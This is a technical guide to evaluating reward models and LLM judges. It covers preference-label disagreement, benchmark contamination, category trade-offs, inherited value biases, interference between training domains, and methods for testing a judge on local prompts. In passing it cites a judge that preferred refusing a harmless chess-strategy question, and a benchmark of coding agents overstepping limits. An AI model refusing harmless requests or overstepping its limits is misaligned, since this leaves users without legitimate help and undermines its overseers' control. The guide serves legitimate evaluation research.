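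The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous prompt to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Better annotators would catch more errors but would still disagree about how long an answer should be.

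Published agreement rates can hide how much annotators disagree. Weighted Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it counts large disagreements more heavily. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, but Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for HelpSteer2 and 0.890 for HelpSteer3.

The higher figures were measured after filtering, and the two HelpSteer2 figures also use different rating scales. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept the three labels that agreed most closely on each pair and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. After this filtering, agreement hardly varies between HelpSteer3's domains: 0.897 for code, 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for science and 0.857 for other languages.

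*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares four ways of relabelling its human-verified preference pairs. For each type of preference, it reports how often the new labels matched the old.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

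All four methods did worse on subjective pairs, and LLMs alone dropped the most. The comparison probably overstates how well the methods that combine people and LLMs perform, because people with LLM tools also made the original labels. Still, the results suggest that a team using LLM labels should check labels about taste and tone more carefully than labels about facts and code.

### What a reward model learns from conflicting labels

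Suppose that 100 annotators compare a short answer with a long one. Sixty always prefer the short answer and 40 always prefer the long one. If a Bradley-Terry reward model trains on all 100 labels and can't tell the groups apart, its best fit gives the short answer a 60% chance of winning. The gap between the two scores is then

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

This average matches no actual annotator, since nobody in either group is undecided. If the developers instead take a majority vote first, the only remaining label favors the short answer. Training then widens the gap for as long as it continues, as if all 100 people had agreed. At a gap of 3, the model would give the short answer a 95% chance of being preferred.

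Both reward models rank the short answer first, so best-of-N would give it to everyone, including the 40 people who wanted the long one. If a GRPO group contains only these two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns a gap of 0.41 and a gap of 3 into the same training signal. If the developers had happened to recruit 60 people who like long answers, the policy would have learned to give long answers instead.

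Conflicting labels can also lead a reward model to learn irrelevant features. In this example, giving both answers the same score produces an average loss of 0.693, and the best possible fit lowers it only to 0.673. If the second group's pairs happened to contain more bullet points, the model could reduce the loss much further by using bullet points to guess which group a label came from. In early experiments, Skywork's developers found that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on features such as text format. Stating the intended preference for each pair helped, though they describe these findings as understudied.

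Zhang and colleagues found that real reward models are also too confident about divisive pairs. Their Bradley-Terry models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed, even when trained on every individual label. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gave the answer it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, compared with 84% on pairs with a clear winner. The researchers had more success with a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. It was 0.16 better than standard reward models at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

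### Contamination

Contamination means that the training data includes test material. A contaminated reward model may score well because it was trained on the test questions, in which case its score is weak evidence of how well it will perform on new prompts.

In 2024, the RewardBench team told Skywork's developers that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork 80K set might overlap with the benchmark. These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B had written. The RewardBench team suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts and that Llama had then reproduced them. A script that looks for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words flagged 5,402 training prompts. Skywork states on its model page that it removed 4,957 pairs, and it recommends the cleaned version, v0.2, to anyone using RewardBench.

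The developers retrained both reward models on the cleaned data and, surprisingly, the scores rose.

| Reward model | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after | Seven-benchmark average, before | Seven-benchmark average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 93.1 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 94.3 | 70.5 | 71.2 |

The RewardBench gains were small, and not every category improved. The 8B model lost 1.1 points on chat, and the 27B model lost 1.5 on hard chat. The two models' averages across seven benchmarks, reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, moved in opposite directions. Together, these results provide no evidence that the overlap had inflated the scores. The overlap was in the prompts, and training on a prompt with different answers doesn't teach a model which of the benchmark's answers is right. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences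 that differed from the benchmark's.

The cleaned dataset still had 445 flagged prompts. The same script flagged 2,394 prompts in Nectar, another popular dataset, and 15,349 in Preference 700K, a mixture used to train many open reward models.

Matching word sequences misses paraphrased prompts and multiple-choice questions with reordered options, as Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Wang is also lead author on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a rival to Skywork's work, and wrote the critique in July 2025, when Skywork had released the V2 models but not their data.

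Without the data, Wang tested the models indirectly. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench ask the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. He removed this instruction and the repeated letters. Four Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, but the experimental 40-million-pair model lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%. That model seems to have learned something specific to the test's format. Its loss amounts to only about 21 of 154 questions, so the result is a reason to suspect contamination but doesn't prove it.

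Skywork's developers had removed any training pair that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and answers for shared sequences as short as five words, had an LLM review the matches, and found no real contamination. This makes direct copying unlikely but doesn't explain the 13.6-point drop.

### What to check before trusting the data

The first check is whether the data covers the team's own preference types. Dataset descriptions can help, but sorting a few hundred random pairs by hand is better. HelpSteer3 excludes potentially unsafe prompts, so a reward model trained only on it gets no direct training in when to refuse. Some preferences are missing from both the data and the usual benchmarks. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their social preferences.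 Higher scores correlated with better accuracy on labelled questions about safety and morality (0.80), but not with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

Next, the team should find out who or what produced the labels, and whether anyone removed disagreements among the labelers. It can then hide the labels on about 100 pairs of each important type and judge the pairs itself. If it agrees with 85% of the labels, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, which is precise enough to reveal a dataset whose labels reflect the wrong standard for a good answer. The team should examine each label it disagrees with, since a consistent difference in taste matters more than a few mistakes.

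Length and format bias are easy to measure. If the chosen answer is longer in 70% of pairs, a model could get 70% of the labels right without reading a word. The team should count this separately for each preference type, then do the same for headings, bullet points and bold text. A high figure isn't always a fault, since a complete answer may need more words, but the data should include plenty of pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer wins. It also helps to check which models wrote the answers. In Magpie, the same model wrote both answers in a pair, while in HelpSteer3 two different models did, so a reward model could learn to recognise the stronger one's style. (Testing the finished judge for style bias is a separate step.)

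Finally, the team should search the data for overlap with the prompts and answers in every benchmark it plans to rely on. Someone has to read the matches, because about 23% of those in Skywork's first search were false alarms. Datasets and benchmarks can also draw on the same source. For example, HelpSteer3 and RMB both take prompts from WildChat, so a model trained on HelpSteer3 may have an advantage on RMB even if no prompt appears in both.

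If the developers haven't released the data, the team can still try Wang's approach of changing something in the benchmark that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the answer format or the order of the options, and comparing the drop in accuracy with that of similar models.

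## Why no single reward model leads in every category

Preference data explains only some of the differences between reward models' category scores. Reward models also inherit strengths and biases from their base model, the language model that developers started from. And when developers train one model to judge several kinds of answer, improving it on one kind can make it worse on another.

### Training data and the base model

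Malik and colleagues trained 120 scalar reward models and tested them on RewardBench 2 to separate the effects of the data and the base model. They trained on the Tulu 3 mixture, the Skywork 80K set, or both, and varied the base model, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The table shows the best model they found for some of the combinations.

| Base model | Data | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
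|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 31.9 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6 | 31.9 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
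| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Both | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 76.1 |

The researchers tried each dataset on five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On all five, the Tulu data gave factuality scores 8.5 to 12.9 points higher, while the Skywork data gave scores 7.4 to 22.4 points higher on focus and 5.2 to 9.1 points higher on safety. Three of the base models are successive versions of the same model, so these aren't five independent tests, but the pattern is too consistent to be luck. GPT-4o chose the winners in the Tulu data and also helped to label the benchmark's factuality items, so part of the factuality gain may just be agreement with GPT-4o.

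Combining the datasets gave the best average on every base model, 1.5 to 8.8 points above the better single dataset, but not the best score in every category. Focus scores were 1.5 to 4.8 points lower than with the Skywork data alone on all five base models, and safety scores were lower on four. Some of the overall gain may come from the larger amount of data, since using only part of the datasets made the reward models worse.

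On mathematics, the base model mattered most, and the choice of data had no consistent effect. The best 7B reward models built on Qwen scored 71.6%, above the 70B models built on Llama 3.1 (69.9%) and Tulu 3 (67.8%). The lead over the Llama model is about three problems out of 183, which is well within chance, but the Qwen models still matched a reward model ten times their size. Qwen also had an advantage before instruction training. Reward models built on the pretrained versions scored 68.3% for Qwen and 61.2% for Llama.

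Later training of the base model also affects a reward model's performance in each category. Tulu 3 8B exists in one version fine-tuned on example answers and another that then went through DPO. A reward model built on the second version scored higher than one built on the first in factuality (75.2% versus 73.3%) and mathematics (62.8% versus 57.9%), but lower in safety (86.0% versus 89.8%). Its average was only half a point higher. Malik and colleagues note that these differences match the changes in the base models' own abilities.

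The length of training can change which categories a reward model does well in. When the researchers trained a Qwen-based model on the Tulu data for a second pass, its average score barely changed, from 63.4 to 63.7. But its safety score fell from 88.0% to 78.4% and its mathematics score from 70.5% to 64.5%, while its focus score rose from 63.2% to 76.0%. Developers who pick the version with the best average may therefore discard one that is much better for a particular team's prompts.

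### Solving problems and judging them

Qwen's lead on mathematics makes sense if a judge that can solve a problem is better at checking other answers to it. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models using RewardMATH, a benchmark with one correct and nine incorrect solutions to each problem. For each solution, they measured the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens of the final answer, given the reasoning before it. They counted the solution with the highest average as the model's choice.

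Across eight models, accuracy at choosing the correct solution correlated at 0.83 with accuracy at solving MATH problems, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97. The method also measures something different from an ordinary judge's verdict. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the correct solution 27.1% of the time by this method but only 13.3% of the time when asked to grade each solution, where guessing would score 10%. A model may therefore have mathematical ability that it doesn't use when asked to judge.

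In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that judges that solved more problems also judged answers better. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, every judge reached about 95% accuracy, so most of the difference between judges seems to come from whether they can work out the answer. But the judges still gave the wrong verdict on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve.

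Sun and colleagues reduced these errors by training a 7B Qwen model to solve each problem before judging it. For questions with known answers, half the reward depended on the solution and half on the verdict. For subjective requests, a scalar reward model assessed the judge's own answer. Average accuracy on four reward model benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. A weak judge may therefore need training in how to judge as well as a stronger base model.

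The link between solving and judging also depends on the problem. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that a model is much more likely to find the first error in a solution if it solved the same problem correctly. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that the link is roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty but not on easy or hard ones. Most models can solve the easy problems, so whether they spot a mistake there depends on other skills. A judge doesn't always have to be as strong as the policy. On the very difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify* (2025), three frontier models were consistently better at checking the steps of their own solutions than at getting those steps right.

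Strong solvers have a weakness that matters when choosing a judge for a particular policy. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. The researchers summarised a judge's usefulness as

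verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a policy answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers that the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when a model judged itself and largest when the judge came from a different family. A Qwen-based judge that is strong in mathematics may therefore help less when training a Qwen policy, although reward models from the policy's own lineage have advantages in PPO. Gains were also larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on tasks that depend on recalling facts, so some categories are harder for judges in general.

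### Values inherited from pretraining

Reward models also inherit their base models' preferences between equally acceptable answers. In a 2025 study, researchers had two reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

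Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the difference holds more widely. They had ten leading reward models, all based on Llama or Gemma, score 263 words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had built to measure two kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency concerns individual goals (success, skills), and communion concerns relationships (friends, love).

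When scoring answers to a question about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that each model scores certain words highly whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten also included many communion words, with an average of 3.7, along with 2.3 agency words.

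A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less certain results. The Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing, so these three results may reflect how readily each model produces the words rather than what it values.

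Christian and colleagues traced the agency and communion difference back to the base models. The pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already showed it in the probabilities they gave to the words, before any instruction training. To find the words on which instruction-tuned models differ most, the researchers used the score

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. A positive score means that Llama is more likely to give the answer. The first factor keeps the score close to zero for tokens that neither model would produce. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap usually grew with model size, so a larger base model is unlikely to remove it.

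The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two small base models, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then held steady. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data narrowed it further. Overcoming most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs or more.

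A reward model built on Qwen leaned more strongly towards communion than one built on Gemma, and even 100,000 preference pairs did not close the gap. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a technique that preserves more of the base model, possibly including its values.

The study doesn't explain why one reward model beats another on mathematics, and it didn't test policies trained against these reward models. Its main evidence is limited to one-word answers. The study is most relevant to questions of taste or personal values, where two sound answers can reflect different priorities. If a user asks whether to take a job abroad, for example, one answer might stress independence and another closeness to family. Preference datasets probably contain few pairs that settle this kind of choice, which would leave the base model's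 leaning in place.

Reward models slightly prefer text from the model they were built on, which fits the same pattern. Malik and colleagues found this by having reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The preference appeared with both the Tulu and the Skywork training data.

### Interference between skills

Developers can try to overcome these differences by training one judge on every kind of preference. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RM-OPD* that this has a built-in drawback for generative reward models. All the skills share the same parameters, so a change that helps the model judge safety may make it worse at judging mathematics.

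Their argument uses gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g_e be the gradient for one domain e, such as mathematics, and g_d the gradient for another domain d. If the training mixture gives the domains weights λ_e and λ_d, one small step changes the loss for domain e by about

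−η × [λ_e‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d(g_e · g_d)]

where η is the learning rate and the sum covers all the other domains. The first term is the progress that domain e makes from its own data. The second adds the effect of the other domains. When two gradients point in similar directions, their product g_e · g_d is positive and each domain helps the other. When they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and each slows the other down.

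Suppose mathematics and safety each have a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, and the dot product of their gradients is −0.5. Mathematics gains 0.5 from its own data and safety subtracts 0.25, so mathematics improves half as fast as it would from its own data alone. If the safety gradient were three times as long, safety would subtract 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 gained, and the mathematics loss would rise even though half of the training data was mathematics.

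Su and colleagues also see the reward as a cause. In this kind of training, it depends only on whether the final verdict is right. A careful critique and a careless one that reach the same verdict earn the same reward, so the model gets no direct guidance on how to reason in each domain.

The researchers tested the effect by adding one domain at a time to the training data of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The scores below are from the original RewardBench.

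| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

The rows in the table are probably separate runs on growing mixtures of the three domains, rather than one model trained on them in sequence, because the last row has exactly the same scores as the model that the researchers trained on all three domains at once.

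Mathematics training raised the mathematics score by 9.8 points and the code score by 4.8, but lowered the safety score by 3.0. Training in one domain can therefore improve or worsen results in another. The safety drop is only about 1.25 standard errors on 740 prompts, but the average over four safety benchmarks fell by a similar amount, from 59.9% to 56.3%.

On the same kind of four-benchmark average, the mathematics score rose from 83.9% to 84.7% when the researchers added code to the mixture. It fell to 81.8% when they also added safety, while the code score continued to rise. The conflict therefore seems to be specifically between safety and mathematics. Its size is uncertain, because the paper's results also vary between runs that should be alike. The specialist trained on mathematics alone averaged 86.9%, while the mathematics-only run in this comparison averaged 83.9%, a difference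 as large as the drop the researchers attribute to safety.

Training a policy on several domains can also cause interference. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) measured the gradients for mathematics and chat while training Llama 3.1 8B and found that they conflicted and differed in size. Training on the two domains caused interference whether it was done in sequence or together, and changing the proportions of the mixture was not enough to remove it. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B performed worse when trained on four domains together than when trained on each separately. Generative reward models learn through similar updates, so they are likely to have the same problem, though its size may differ.

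### Combining specialists into one model

Su and colleagues' remedy is to train the skills separately and then transfer them to a single model. They first trained three specialist judges, one each for mathematics, code and safety, on about 25,000 preference pairs per domain. They then trained a student from the same base model through on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from teachers' reactions to its own writing:

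1. The student writes a critique and a verdict for a pair of answers.
2. The specialist for that domain reads the student's text and gives the probability that it would have written each token itself.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens that the specialist considers more likely than the student did, and lowers the probability of those it considers less likely.

The signal for each token is log q − log p, where q is the specialist's probability and p is the student's. The signal is +1.1 if the specialist gives a token a 60% chance and the student gives it 20%, and −2.3 if the specialist gives it 5% and the student 50%. The student therefore gets feedback on every step of its critique, including the steps before a correct verdict.

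Critiques of mathematics were much longer than the others and made up 63% of the tokens, against 22% for code and 15% for safety, so the researchers reweighted the domains to count equally. Without this step, the code score fell by 3.4 points and the safety score by 2.5, while mathematics hardly changed. The researchers also showed each specialist a list of criteria that the student never saw. The safety list, for example, includes a warning that refusing a harmless request is a real failure.

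The scores below are for the DeepSeek base model, with each domain averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 65.5 |
| Three specialists, each in its own domain | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| One model, mixed training | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| One model, distilled from the specialists | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

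The distilled model came close to the specialists on mathematics and code and beat the safety specialist. It scored 3.3 points higher on average than the mixed-training model, but about half of this lead depended on the criteria, which neither the specialists' original training nor the mixed training used. Without the criteria, the distilled model's average fell 1.7 points to about 77.8%, still above mixed training but below the specialists.

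With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base, distillation recovered less of the specialists' advantage over mixed training. Over 16 benchmark subsets, the specialists averaged 77.4%, the distilled model 75.4% and the mixed-training model 71.5%. On RewardBench 2 mathematics, the specialist scored 62.8%, the distilled model 54.1% and the mixed-training model 47.0%, so distillation recovered less than half of the specialist's advantage.

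Results outside the three training domains were mixed. With the DeepSeek base, the distilled model scored higher than the mixed-training model on a chat test (61.0% vs. 58.1%) but lower on pairs of creative texts (65.0% vs. 67.7%).

The method also requires every specialist judge to share the student's tokenizer and expose its token probabilities, which rules out commercial models that return only text. Each prompt goes to one specialist according to its source dataset, so a prompt that involves both safety and coding gets guidance on only one of them. Su and colleagues have tested the method only on 7-billion-parameter models.

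### Whether specialisation is permanent

A stronger base model should help where a reward model lacks ability, but larger models did not score higher in every category. With the combined data, moving from Llama 8B to Llama 70B raised a reward model's factuality score by 7.0 points and its mathematics score by 8.2. Its focus score fell by 4.2 points, and its scores for precise instructions and safety also fell slightly. Moving from Tulu 8B to Tulu 70B showed the same pattern, with focus falling from 88.9% to 77.8%. Malik and colleagues tried fewer training settings on the larger models, which may explain some of the losses.

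Distillation narrows the gaps caused by interference, but a judge keeps many of its base model's strengths and weaknesses. Su and colleagues used the same data and method on both of their base models. On RewardBench 2, the distilled Qwen model scored 84.0% on safety and 54.1% on mathematics, while the distilled DeepSeek model scored 70.2% and 79.2%. A team choosing between them would still have to trade safety against mathematics.

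Still, this trade-off between mathematics and safety isn't necessary, because a judge can recognise a correct proof without rewarding harmful answers. Su and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the best way of "destroying" an opponent in chess. The mixed-training judge preferred a refusal, while the distilled judge correctly treated the question as an ordinary request for strategy and preferred the answer that gave some. Better training resolved an apparent conflict between safety and helpfulness. One model could eventually lead in every category that has correct answers. Each new generation of base models also makes past category rankings less reliable.

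Some preferences conflict, however, and a stronger base model cannot resolve the conflict. If two users send identical prompts but want answers of different lengths, a reward model that sees only the prompt and the answer cannot match both users' preferences.

A judge can handle these cases if its input includes the standard it should apply, such as the lists of users' wishes in the personalisation tests. The same model could then reward a short answer for one user and a long one for another. When users have not stated a preference, developers would still have to choose the standard or accept the base model's leaning.

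## Testing a candidate judge on your own prompts

Benchmark scores and training data can narrow the field to a few candidates. The next step is to test them on the team's own prompts, with answers from the policy the team plans to train. During training, a reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that its accuracy on other prompts and other models' answers may therefore be misleading.

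Some judges carry over well to a model whose answers weren't used to calibrate them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four other models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. Across all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in each run, the judge's average reward never exceeded the share of answers that were right. This check used an answer key, and a team without one needs a labelled sample.

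### The procedure

1. Sort the training prompts by preference type, and draw a random sample from each type that a model will judge.
2. Have the policy answer each prompt twice, with the sampling settings planned for training.
3. Have two people label every pair independently, without seeing any judge's verdict. They pick the better answer or call a tie, and write one line explaining why.
4. Run every candidate on the same pairs, with the instructions, rubric and output format it will have in training.
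5. Compare the candidates within each preference type, using only the pairs with a clear winner.

Two answers from one policy are often closer in quality than the right and wrong answers in a benchmark, so every candidate judge may score lower than it does on the leaderboard. If too many pairs are ties, the team can sample more answers per prompt and label two that clearly differ. For prompts with checkable answers, a reference answer or a set of tests can replace one of the two human labelers.

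The team should save everything it used in step 4. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats prompts, rubrics and thresholds as parts of the reward function that should be versioned along with the model. If the team changes a judge's prompt, it should therefore consider the judge a new candidate.

### How many pairs to label

Suppose one candidate is right on 80% of pairs and another on 85%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to tell two models apart when both take the same test. For two judges it can be written as

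n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the true gap in accuracy and d is the share of pairs on which the judges give different verdicts. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the usual threshold for a significant result, in standard errors, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of reaching it.

If the two judges make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 29% of pairs, and the team needs 903 pairs. But real judges tend to fail on the same pairs, which lowers the number needed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only about 15%, and roughly 460 pairs are enough.

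| Gap to detect | Judges disagree on 15% | On 20% | On 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,936 | 3,917 | 5,683 |
| 5 points | 464 | 621 | 903 |
| 10 points | 110 | 150 | 220 |

With 464 pairs and 15% disagreement, the judges differ on about 70 pairs. The better judge should be right on about 46 of these and the other on about 23. The paired test from earlier gives 23 / √70, or about 2.8 standard errors. The result will vary by chance, but it will stay above 1.96 in about four tests out of five. The test may still detect a smaller gap, but it will miss it more often.

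When two candidate judges are run on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree show which judge is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about paired tests in general. A team can therefore run both judges on 464 unlabelled pairs and have people label only the 70 or so on which the judges disagree. To know how accurate either judge is, the team still needs labels on a random sample of the other pairs.

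These numbers apply to each preference type separately. Testing six types with 464 pairs each takes nearly 2,800 pairs, so a team may settle for detecting 10-point gaps on its less important types. Comparing four candidates with one another takes six comparisons, and a strict correction for the added chance of a lucky result raises the number of pairs needed by about half.

Similar prompts also make a sample less informative. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 6.6 points, mostly because of a few subjects. The formula gave a required sample of 432 items, but correcting for this clustering raised that to 13,621. One pair per prompt is therefore better than ten pairs from each of a few prompts. With three of the five standard calculators that Kotawala checked, a user who adjusts the result for pairing in the obvious way also gets half the correct number.

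### Agreement beyond chance

When a judge labels single answers as pass or fail, raw agreement with people can overstate how well it works. Suppose people mark 10 of 100 answers as harmful. Judge A passes everything. Judge B catches 7 of the 10 but also flags 7 harmless answers. Both agree with people on 90 answers, even though Judge A catches none of the harmful ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P_o as the observed agreement and P_e as the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label,

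κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Judge A's expected agreement is 0.90, so its kappa is 0. Judge B flags 14 answers, so its expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.788, and its kappa is 0.53. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites an example of the same effect in practice, a judge with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

For pairs shown in random order, chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of 0.60 and 85% gives 0.70, so kappa provides no information for comparing judges beyond what accuracy already provides.

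Kappa becomes unreliable when one label is very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation. On two others, its kappa was −0.01 and −0.02, because those violations were so rare that a few disagreements were enough to bring it down to about zero. A team with rare failures should add extra examples of them to the sample and report false positives and false negatives separately.

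By a common convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as one industry standard and notes that many texts recommend 0.80. A fixed threshold doesn't account for how hard the examples are to label, so it is better to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge had a kappa of 0.71 with human annotators, who had 0.76 with one another. A kappa of 0.71 is close to human agreement on that task, but it would be mediocre on one where people reach 0.95.

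*Judge's Verdict* (2025) measures how many standard deviations a judge's average kappa with human annotators lies from the average kappa between those annotators, and counts a judge within one standard deviation as human-like. With only three annotators, as in that study, the standard deviation is a rough estimate.

### Swapping the order of answers

To test an LLM judge for bias towards the first or last answer, the team runs every pair in both orders and counts how often the judge's choice flips. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that, for four judges on JudgeBench, the verdicts in the first order were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs that did not flip, but on only 47% to 51% of those that did. Verdicts on flipped pairs were therefore close to chance, so counting those pairs as ties loses little information.

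Position bias varies greatly between models. On a set of rated summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 comparisons, of which 68 favoured the second summary and 38 the first.

The test should use the same output format as training. To save time, some teams read the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not have started its answer with a verdict. The verdict flipped on 89.7% of these pairs when it was read from the first token, and on 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. The shortcut barely changed accuracy in most conditions, so it mainly misleads teams testing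 for bias.

A judge can notice a real difference between two answers and still flip when their order is swapped. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges had to tell an original piece of machine learning research from a copy with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time. For hard material, the team may learn more by reading both explanations than by discarding the pair.

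Scalar reward models score one answer at a time, so swapping the answers can't affect them. But they can still be biased by where the correct option appears within a multiple-choice question. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by moving the correct option around. All five favoured some positions, with differences of 2% to 28%.

### Length, format and tone

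Fein and colleagues also tested for length bias on school mathematics problems. Each reward model compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. A judge without length bias would do equally well with both versions of the correct solution. An older model did much better with the long version. Several recent models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse with the long version and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

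A local test should therefore check for bias both for and against length and formatting. To test length, the team has a language model lengthen the right answer in each pair, and separately the wrong one, without changing the substance. The team then compares the judge's accuracy on each version with its accuracy on the original pairs. It tests formatting the same way, by adding or removing headings, bullet points and bold text. Someone should read a sample of the rewrites, because a longer version can introduce a new error or correct an old one.

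*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a cheaper method that uses existing labels. It selects pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A judge that always picks the shorter answer would get every pair right, so the team also needs a matching set in which people preferred the longer answer.

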